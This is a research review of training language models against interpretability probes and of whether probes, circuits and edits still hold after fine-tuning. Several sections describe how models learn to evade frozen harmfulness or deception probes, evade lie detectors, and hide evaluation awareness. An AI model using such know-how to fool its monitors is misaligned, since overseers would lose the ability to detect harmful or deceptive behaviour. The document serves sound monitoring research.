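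The source of the test examples also matters. The harmfulness probes in the table read completions from a published dataset, and in one of the additional tests the original model wrote them. These results show that a probe can recognise harmful text when the trained model processes it, but a monitor would have to catch harmful answers that the trained model writes itself. Those may be harder to detect, because training has pushed the model away from answers that its probes could flag. A better test would collect the trained model's remaining harmful answers, label them by reading them, and measure how many a refitted probe catches.

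In one harmless dessert recipe from a trained Llama, a refitted probe gave its highest scores to the word "bomb". The researchers take this as a sign that the harmful concept is still detectable. It could equally be a false alarm caused by a word that often appears in harmful text.

### Labels and rewards instead of penalties

Penalizing a probe's score during training can directly teach the model to evade the probe, because the gradient passes through the probe and indicates which way to move the activations. A developer can avoid passing the gradient through the probe by using it to choose between finished responses instead.

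Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, tried both approaches on Gemma-3-1B, a small model without safety training. For the preference method, they sampled five responses to each toxic comment, labelled the one with the lowest probe score as preferred and the one with the highest as rejected, and trained on the pairs with DPO. For comparison, they also labelled pairs with a classifier that read only the text. For the penalty method, they fine-tuned the model on toxic comments and added a frozen probe's estimate of toxicity to the loss. The penalty method might help a developer who wants a model to learn from unfiltered text without copying its tone.

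| Training | Toxic responses | AUROC of the training probe | AUROC of a refitted probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, labels from a text classifier | 11% | none used | 0.770 |
| DPO, labels from one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.926 |
| DPO, labels from ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.992 |
| Fine-tuning, no penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.958 |
| Fine-tuning, penalty from one frozen probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.973 |

The original model gave toxic responses to 22 or 23% of prompts. DPO with probe labels reduced this rate, and the probes stayed accurate. With the penalty, the probe used in training lost some accuracy, but a refitted probe did not. Wehner and Fritz think the scores fell for both toxic and non-toxic responses while the responses' ranking mostly stayed the same, so resetting the threshold would restore much of the probe's usefulness.

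Wehner and Fritz measured toxicity on 100 prompts and ran each method once, so the drop from 38% to 35% is a difference of three responses. The AUROCs after DPO may also be imprecise, because toxic responses had become rare. These results don't establish that preference training is safer than a penalty, but it could plausibly be safer because DPO's loss depends on the probabilities the model gives to the two responses. Moving activations across the probe's boundary doesn't lower that loss unless it also changes those probabilities. This doesn't explain why detection got worse with labels from a text classifier, since that method has no gradient through a probe either. Wehner and Fritz suggest that learning to tell responses apart by their probe scores encourages the model to keep the features the probe uses. They can't tell whether the model stopped producing toxic thoughts or only toxic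 text.

They also found that ten probes trained on different samples of the same data had an average cosine similarity of only 0.25, or an angle of about 76°. Many directions can therefore detect the same property. In the harmfulness experiments, the updated probes rotated by up to about 90° during training. Some of this rotation may reflect the choice among equally good directions rather than a change in how the model represents harm.

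Another way to prevent evasion is to read the activations of a model that training can't change. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) did this in *Features as Rewards* to reduce false claims by Gemma-3-12B. One set of probes flagged doubtful claims in the model's answers, and the model then chose whether to maintain, retract or correct each one. Other probes scored the retractions and corrections, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring ones more likely. During training, the scoring probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the text. The model in training could change those activations only by changing what it wrote. It could still have learned to write text that scored higher than it deserved, as can happen with any learned reward.

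The complete system reduced false claims by 58%, mostly for reasons other than the training. Ten percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place, 13 from retractions and corrections, and 35 from the model writing more carefully after these were inserted into its answer. With the same monitoring and inserted corrections, the original model made roughly 31% fewer false claims.

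Prasad and colleagues then ran the scoring probes on the trained model's own activations, and the corrections the probes selected were about as successful as before. This suggests that training preserved the probes' ranking, although the check used only one random seed. The trained model also made about as many factual claims per answer as the original (63.4 compared with 63.6), so it hadn't improved by saying less. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the results with largely the same prompts and tools that had produced the probes' training labels, so any systematic error in its judgements would have affected both the labels and the results. Prasad and colleagues accept that longer training might still lead the model to evade the probes.

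### Correcting a reward for one concept

A developer can also use a probe to cancel an unwanted part of an existing reward. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, replace the reward r with r − λs, where s is a score for the unwanted concept, from a probe, a steering vector or an SAE feature. They start from a standard result about training with a reward r and a KL penalty of weight β. The best possible model gives a response y a probability proportional to

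p_base(y) · exp(r(y)/β).

Suppose a model is equally likely to write an answer with or without bold text, and annotators' habits make the reward 1 higher for the bold version. With β = 1, training raises the probability of bold text to e/(1 + e), or 73%. Subtracting a score of 1 for bold text from the reward brings the probability back to 50%.

This works as intended only if the score measures bold text and nothing else. Bhalla and colleagues tested it on five kinds of formatting in Llama-3.1-8B, counting each with a simple text search so that the evaluation didn't depend on the probes. Correcting for one kind usually reduced the others too, as if a linear probe for bold text had learned to detect heavy formatting in general. SAE features had fewer side effects but also reduced the targeted formatting less. In another experiment, the researchers tried to prevent four behaviours that the training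 data encouraged only for certain prompts, such as flattering users who asked about physics. Even with the best method for each behaviour, the improvement was statistically reliable for only one, inventing links to support resources.

Reward correction worked better for refusals. In models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, it most consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without increasing refusals of harmless ones. Steering the model towards refusal during training did worse, and afterwards the steering vector had less effect on refusals. Computing a new vector from the trained model only partly restored the effect. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to counteract the steering because the data still rewarded compliance.

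In these studies, behaviour improved most clearly when training couldn't lower the score just by moving activations past a fixed boundary. But preventing this doesn't guarantee an improvement. Cundy and Gleave (2025) found that training on preferences labelled by a lie detector could lead a model either to be honest or to evade the detector, depending on factors such as the detector's quality, the training algorithm and how strongly training kept the model close to the original.

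### Measures kept out of training

A developer can check for evasion with a measure that played no part in training, but that measure has to fail in different ways from the original probe. In the two-number network, she could hold back a second probe on v, trained on other examples, but both probes would miss every harmful request once training had lowered v to −1. Checking the output or using a probe on u would reveal the problem.

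Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Say What They Think*, used a different kind of held-out measure. They wanted models' written reasoning to match the models' internal computation. For example, a model multiplying 23 by 14 may write the partial products, 92 and 230, and then their sum, 322, but recall 322 from memory instead of adding. To test whether the model was adding, they changed a partial product, say from 92 to 95, and checked whether the sum became 325. They trained a probe to predict the result of this test from the model's activations. They then trained the models, in most cases rewarding correct answers and also written reasoning that matched the probe's prediction.

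They did the same for two other tasks. The first used questions that require an intermediate fact, such as who a person's spouse is when the question asks for the spouse's mother. The second used multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, where the model should state in its written reasoning that it used the hint if it did.

For each task, they also measured agreement with a second tool that they hadn't used in training. The table shows the gain averaged across three models, on a scale from 0 to 1. For each model and task, it uses the training method that did best according to the probe.

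| Task | Gain by the training probe | Gain by the held-out tool | Held-out tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with an intermediate fact | 0.19 | 0.08 | translating activations into words |
| Misleading hints | 0.12 | 0.09 | whether the hint changes the answer |
| Multiplication | 0.10 | 0.05 | attention to the partial products |

The held-out tools also show that agreement improved, but on two of the tasks they show only about half the gain that the probe does. Some of the improvement may be specific to the probe. Choosing the method by its probe score also favours the probe's results, and the tools may use their scales differently. The gains match most closely on the hint task, where the two measures have the most in common because the probe had learned to predict how much a hint shifts the probability of the hinted answer.

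Hong and colleagues also intervened on the models directly. Among the multiplication problems where the readings had moved towards agreement, changing a partial product altered the output 29% of the time before training and 72% afterwards. This is good evidence that the models had begun to use the numbers they wrote. But the researchers had used the probe to pick these problems, which tends to exaggerate the change, and the effect was smaller across the whole test set. On the other two tasks, interventions had almost the same effect before and after training. Training on those tasks had mainly changed what the models reported about their reasoning, for instance by making them stop claiming steps they hadn't taken.

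### Training the model to be readable

Developers can also train a model so that chosen information stays easy to read. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, attaches small linear classifiers, called heads, to a model's activations and trains them together with the model:

L = L_language + w · L_heads.

The first term is the usual loss for predicting text. The second is high when the heads can't extract the chosen information, such as whether a particular word has appeared. Hiding that information therefore increases the loss, whereas a penalty on a harmfulness probe rewards activations that score low. Frozen probes can also lose accuracy during training that doesn't use them, but the heads adapt as the model changes.

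The heads could still come to rely on an encoding that only they can decode, so Dingeto tested the result with new, independently fitted probes. For 64 chosen words in Pythia-160M, a small language model, these probes reached an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 without the heads. The language loss rose by 0.010, with a confidence interval that included zero. With 512 words, the AUROC was as high, but the language loss rose by 0.14 to 0.20.

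An earlier attempt with 512 words failed, but only the independent probes revealed this. The heads' loss fell as low as training could bring it, yet a new probe could not detect the words. Most of the words were rare, so the heads had learned to predict "absent" every time. If a word is present in 1% of cases, always giving it a probability of 0.01 produces an average loss of 0.056, compared with 0.693 for a probability of 0.5. Dingeto fixed this by giving present and absent cases equal total weight, so that no constant prediction could bring the average loss below 0.693.

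This method can keep information readable without making the model use it, as a head on v would in the two-number network. It also needs correct labels, which are easy to get for the words in a text but much harder for whether a model believes what it says.

### Should developers train on a model's internals?

In "The Most Forbidden Technique" (2025), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz argues that developers should never train a model on interpretability signals, because the model may learn to defeat the tools used to audit it without behaving any better. In the frozen-probe runs, this happened within 50 training steps. The argument is strongest for deception. In the harmfulness experiments, a judge could assess the answers, so the researchers could see that the falling penalty hadn't made the models safe. Developers have the most to gain from training on internals when they can't judge a model's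 answers, but then they also can't tell whether the training worked.

Refitting the probe doesn't fully answer this objection, because refitting requires labelled examples. The honesty probes were trained on a dataset in which models had been told to deceive. If a model's own deception became less like those examples during training, a refitted probe could still have a high AUROC on the dataset but miss that deception.

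Interpretability researcher Neel Nanda takes the opposite view in "It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training" (2026). *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* also argues that both the benefits and the risks need more experiments. The best argument for this position is that training on outputs alone has a similar flaw. It rewards answers that look good to the grader, and a model can learn to produce them without acquiring the intended behaviour. A developer who never trains on internals still has this problem and gives up a signal that might help with it. Results have also varied with how the probe was used. The frozen-probe penalty left models harmful, while updated probes reduced harm and left the property readable. A complete ban would treat these methods alike, and without research nobody would know which are safe enough to use.

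The two positions conflict less than their titles suggest, because someone can support experiments on small models and still object to training a widely used model against the only probes that might reveal its deception. The experiments so far are also short. The harmfulness runs used 50 steps of 16 prompts, or 800 completions, and longer training gives a model many more opportunities to learn to evade a detector. A more informative experiment would run for much longer and use a model trained to deceive about facts the researchers knew. They could then count the model's lies and compare that count with the number the refitted probes detected.

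## Do earlier findings still hold after a model has been fine-tuned or edited?

Most changes to a model, such as fine-tuning it for a new task or correcting outdated facts, are unrelated to the interpretability tools used on it. This kind of training doesn't reward the model for defeating existing probes, SAE features and circuits, but it can still make them out of date.

In the two-number network, a probe on v reads s perfectly, although the output, 2u, doesn't depend on v. Fine-tuning could affect these findings in three ways:

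| Network after fine-tuning | Old probe on v | Refitted probe | Setting v to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| v = s, output = 2u | always right | always right | no effect |
| v = −s, output = 2u | always wrong | always right | no effect |
| v = s, output = u + v | always right | always right | halves the output |

When v becomes −s, it still carries the information, but the researcher needs a new probe to read it. When the output becomes u + v, both probes remain perfectly accurate although the mechanism has changed, so she'll notice the change only if she repeats the intervention.

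### Findings that survived fine-tuning

Several studies from 2024 found that much of what was known about a model still held after the model was changed. Prakash and colleagues studied how Llama-7B keeps track of which object is in which box. The circuit they found in the original model also did this task in versions fine-tuned on instructions or arithmetic. Those versions did better at the task mainly because the same circuit handled information about position better.

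Kissane and colleagues found that SAEs trained on a base model could usually reconstruct the activations of its chat version, though not for every model they tried. Reconstruction is a weak test, because Korznikov and colleagues found that SAEs with mostly wrong dictionaries also reconstructed activations well.

Andrew Lee and colleagues trained GPT-2 on preferences to make its text less toxic. The MLP weights that promote toxic words hardly changed, but the model learned to shift its activations so that those weights had less influence. So a claim about which words these weights can promote still held after training, but a claim about their effect on ordinary prompts did not. Boglioni and colleagues found similar evidence when they tested unlearning, because email addresses the model had supposedly forgotten came back.

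### Circuits that moved

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, found much more change. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on a target task, such as arithmetic, while also training them to keep their performance on school science questions. At intervals during training, they searched for the target task's circuit again and computed three measures:

- Circuit distance adds up, over all edges, how much the effect of patching each edge has changed since the start.
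- Circuit stability is the correlation between two rankings of the edges, each from a random 20% of the data at the same point in training.
- Circuit conflict counts the conditions in the circuits for the target task and the science questions that can't all hold at once.

The table gives some of the results for Mistral, with distances in units of 10⁻⁵.

| Target task | Distance, attention | Distance, MLPs | Stability, attention | Stability, MLPs |
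|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing repeated text | 1.65 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Reversing a list | 1.54 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Facts from FEVER | 1.15 | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Facts from zsRE | 1.20 | 0.41 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| Choosing "he" or "she" | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that attention circuits, which they associate with skills, change a lot during training, while MLP circuits, which they associate with knowledge, mostly stay the same. The pronoun task is an exception. Circuits also changed when the researchers trained the model on 500 examples it already answered correctly.

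However, circuit distance adds up the changes in edge effects, so it doesn't distinguish a circuit that moves to different edges from one that gets stronger on the same edges. Suppose three edges have effects of 4, 1 and 0. If training doubles them to 8, 2 and 0, the distance is 5, although the edges keep the same ranking. If the first two edges swap effects, giving 1, 4 and 0, the distance is 6. Chen and colleagues divide the total by the largest range of effects, which makes tasks easier to compare but doesn't separate the two cases. The strengthening that Prakash and colleagues reported would therefore count as movement by this measure, so the two studies conflict less than they seem to.

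Some of the distance may also be noise, because a stability of 0.59 means that two samples of the data give quite different rankings in the same model. A useful negative control would be the distance between two circuits found by using different samples on an unchanged model.

### Choosing what to train from an old circuit

Some developers use a circuit to decide which parts of a model to fine-tune, and freeze the rest. Chen and colleagues compared this with training all the weights and with training an equal number of randomly chosen components. On arithmetic, both restricted methods did better than training everything, but the circuit had no clear advantage over the random choice. For circuits of 500 to 4,000 components, accuracy was 71 to 76% when training the circuit and 72 to 75% when training random components. On four-option science questions, accuracy was 24 to 27% with either method,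 which is about what guessing would give, so we can't tell much from this result about which method better preserves the ability to answer them.

In another experiment, Mistral was trained to forget either hazardous biology or the skill of continuing repeated text. Training the located components gave a forgetting score of 0.736 for biology, compared with 0.716 for random components. For repeated text, the scores were 0.955 and 0.952. Chen and colleagues argue that locating components seems to work for knowledge because MLP circuits move so little. The scores fit this explanation, but the 0.02 difference for biology is weak support for it.

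Old circuits may have done no better than random components for reasons other than drift. Wang and Veitch found that interventions at random attention heads often worked as well as those at selected heads, even though the model's weights hadn't changed. A third experiment gives better evidence for drift. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the whole model on arithmetic, located the circuit afterwards, then restored the original weights and trained only the components in that later circuit. In their plots, this improved accuracy on both arithmetic and the science questions.

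They call this "future" localization, but it relies on hindsight, because a developer would have to complete the full fine-tuning before knowing which components to train. They suggest that gradients might predict the later circuit in advance, but there is little evidence for this so far. When they located the circuit with a gradient-based method instead of a learned mask, the circuit distance was lower (1.27 compared with 1.55), but arithmetic accuracy was 73% instead of 74%.

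### Old probes on a fine-tuned model

Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, tested probes from a base model on a model fine-tuned from it. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the sign § in its answer whenever it classified a prompt as part of an evaluation, without mentioning this in its reasoning. The sign gave them a label for each prompt. They then used ten probes fitted on the original Qwen, unchanged, to predict the sign from activations that came before it.

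Four of the probes were differences in means between prompts such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". The other six came from passages in which the original Qwen said it might be in a test. The table shows the AUROC just before the model began its reasoning, where the probes did best overall.

| Test prompts | Best probe | Probe from 16 prompt pairs |
|---|---|---|
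| WildChat (real conversations) | 0.794 | 0.477 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.850 | 0.931 |
| EvalAwareBench (harmful requests with added test cues) | 0.512 | 0.494 |
| Triggers (harmful tasks with hints of a test) | 0.527 | 0.443 |
| Median | 0.661 | 0.485 |

As a negative control, Donnelly and colleagues scored 12 neutral directions, choosing layers the same way. The 95th percentile of their scores was 0.692, so neutral directions can score as high as even the best probe's median. The high scores on BBH are also less impressive than they look, because each BBH prompt begins with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicts the sign with an AUROC of 0.973.

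These scores don't show that fine-tuning broke the probes, because both the model and the label had changed. The fine-tuned model wrote the sign on 72% of prompts where the original Qwen had written that the question looked like a test, and on 17% of the others. But it wrote the sign on only 11% of prompts where the original had written that the user seemed to be evaluating it, and on 24% of the others. A probe that still detected suspicion about the user's purpose would therefore score badly against the new label.

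To find the cause, a researcher would score each probe on the original Qwen's remarks for the same prompts, then refit it on the fine-tuned model with the sign as the label. If the old probe did well on the original model but only the refitted one did well on the fine-tuned model, the information would have moved. If the old probe did badly on both models, it was probably weak from the start.

Steering with the direction from 16 prompt pairs could still change how often the sign appeared, even though the direction's median detection score was no better than chance. On WildChat, steering towards "evaluation" raised the share of answers with the sign from 14.8% to 37.5%, and steering towards "deployment" lowered it to 0.9%. Steering with random vectors of the same length would show how much of this effect is specific to the direction. But a developer who discarded the direction because of its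 detection score might lose a useful way to control the model.

### Retraining the reader

If an old tool fails on a changed model, the obvious remedy is to retrain it on that model. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that this can make it worse. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to play a guessing game, in which each copy gave clues to a secret word, such as "leaf" or "moon", without saying it. They then gave activation oracles the copies' activations and asked them to name the word. For copies trained only on the game, the results were:

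| Oracle trained on | Exact word | Exact word or a close associate |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94% | 99% |
| A copy with a different secret word | 71% | 86% |
| A copy with the same secret word | 35% | 51% |

The oracle that had not been trained on any fine-tuned copy did best. An oracle trained on the copy with "leaf" was worst at reading "leaf", even though linear probes could still decode the word inside that oracle. The differences between oracles were smaller for copies trained to refuse any request for the word, which were harder for all the oracles to read.

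Each copy had only one secret word, so a probe could succeed by recognising the copy rather than the word. Bersia and Gaintseva acknowledge this for their probes on the copies' activations. They also used a method that didn't need a trained probe, subtracting the original model's average activation from a copy's and converting the difference into scores for words. The secret word ranked high when the copies were giving clues, which is better evidence that the activations contained the word itself.

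The blind spot may have arisen because the secret word was present throughout the oracle's training. Suppose a reader predicts ŷ = a + b·v, and v is 1 in every training example. Training can determine only the sum a + b, so b could be zero, and the reader would then ignore v. Anyone refitting a tool should therefore include examples with and without the property. Researchers usually do this for probes, but it's easy to overlook when training a general-purpose reader on a single modified model.

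### Edits on top of edits

ROME and MEMIT rely on statistics of the MLP's hidden activations to protect other knowledge. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, show why this protection weakens when facts arrive one at a time. Without its tuning constants, the basic update is

W_t = W_{t−1} + r_t k_tᵀ (K₀K₀ᵀ + k_t k_tᵀ)⁻¹,

where k_t is the hidden activation for the subject of edit t, r_t is the correction to the MLP's output, and K₀ contains activations for knowledge from the original training. K₀ doesn't include earlier edits, so nothing protects edit 20 from edit 500. Newer methods, such as versions of AlphaEdit, add the activations from earlier edits to the bracket. But the update still has no term that subtracts what those edits already contribute to the output for k_t.

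Liu and colleagues illustrate the difference with a single weight. The activation is always 1, K₀K₀ᵀ is also 1, and every edit has the same correction r. The total change to the weight is then:

| Number of edits | Basic update | Earlier activations added | Earlier contributions also subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5r | 0.5r | 0.5r |
| 100 | 50r | 4.2r | 0.99r |
| 10,000 | 5,000r | 8.8r | 1.00r |

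This is a worst case, since real edits don't all push in the same direction. Liu and colleagues' method, shown in the last column, keeps a copy of the original weights and uses it to compute every activation and correction, so the result is the same as making all the edits at once.

This equivalence holds only if the method treats each edited layer separately. An edit to layer 4 changes the activations that reach layer 5, so statistics from the original model no longer describe layer 5's input. A circuit found in layer 5, or a probe trained on it, can become inaccurate for the same reason, even if nobody edits that layer.

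On Llama-3-8B, MEMIT and AlphaEdit both failed within about 2,000 single edits. With Liu and colleagues' version of MEMIT, Qwen3-8B gave the new answer for 98.8% of facts after 1,000 edits and 91.3% after 10,000. Because of rounding errors, a version that updated its running results at each step, instead of recomputing the weights from the originals, reached only 81.2% after 10,000 edits.

Even the best version did poorly on unrelated prompts. On CounterFact, one of the two sets of facts tested, the edited model gave the original answer to only 11.3% of these prompts after 1,000 edits and 8.8% after 10,000. Over the same period, its MMLU score fell only from 72.5% to 70.5%. A steady score on a general benchmark is therefore poor evidence that an edited model's other facts are intact.

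### What to test again

Which findings need retesting depends on how the model changed:

| Change | What to test again | Labelled data to use | What the data can't cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on another task | Old and refitted probes, and the ablations behind each causal claim | The original test set and the new model's own answers | Behaviour that appears only in situations outside both sets |
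| Fine-tuning on the task a circuit performs | The circuit's location, using two samples of prompts | Paired prompts that differ in one respect | Prompts in other formats |
| Training against a behaviour | Whether the old components can still produce it | Prompts unlike those used in training | Triggers nobody has thought of |
| Editing facts | Earlier edits, related facts, and findings in later layers | Paraphrases, and unrelated questions with their old answers | Facts not on the list |
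| Retraining an SAE or oracle | Whether it still finds known concepts | Examples with and without each concept | Concepts nobody has labelled |

The developer should keep the old model and run each test on both versions. Otherwise, she can't tell whether a low score comes from the change or from a finding that was weak to begin with. For causal claims, she should also repeat the random-component control, because fine-tuning may have made other components just as effective.

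A developer who uses a probe as an alarm should first test the old probe on the changed model at its old threshold, counting missed cases and false alarms as well as computing the AUROC. The test set has to be large enough to show a decline. Suppose the probe used to catch 95% of harmful answers and now catches 36 out of 40. Its new rate is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 77% to 96%. Because that interval includes the old rate, the developer can't conclude that the probe has got worse.

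A researcher retesting a probe on a changed model can reuse labels that describe the text, such as "this passage is toxic", because they stay correct when the model changes. She has to collect new labels for facts about the model itself, such as "the model recognised this prompt as a test". Donnelly and colleagues could do this only because they had trained their model to write a sign of what it had recognised. If an ordinary model gives no such sign, she can test the probe on related properties that she can label, but a good score on those doesn't show that the probe still detects the property she cares about.
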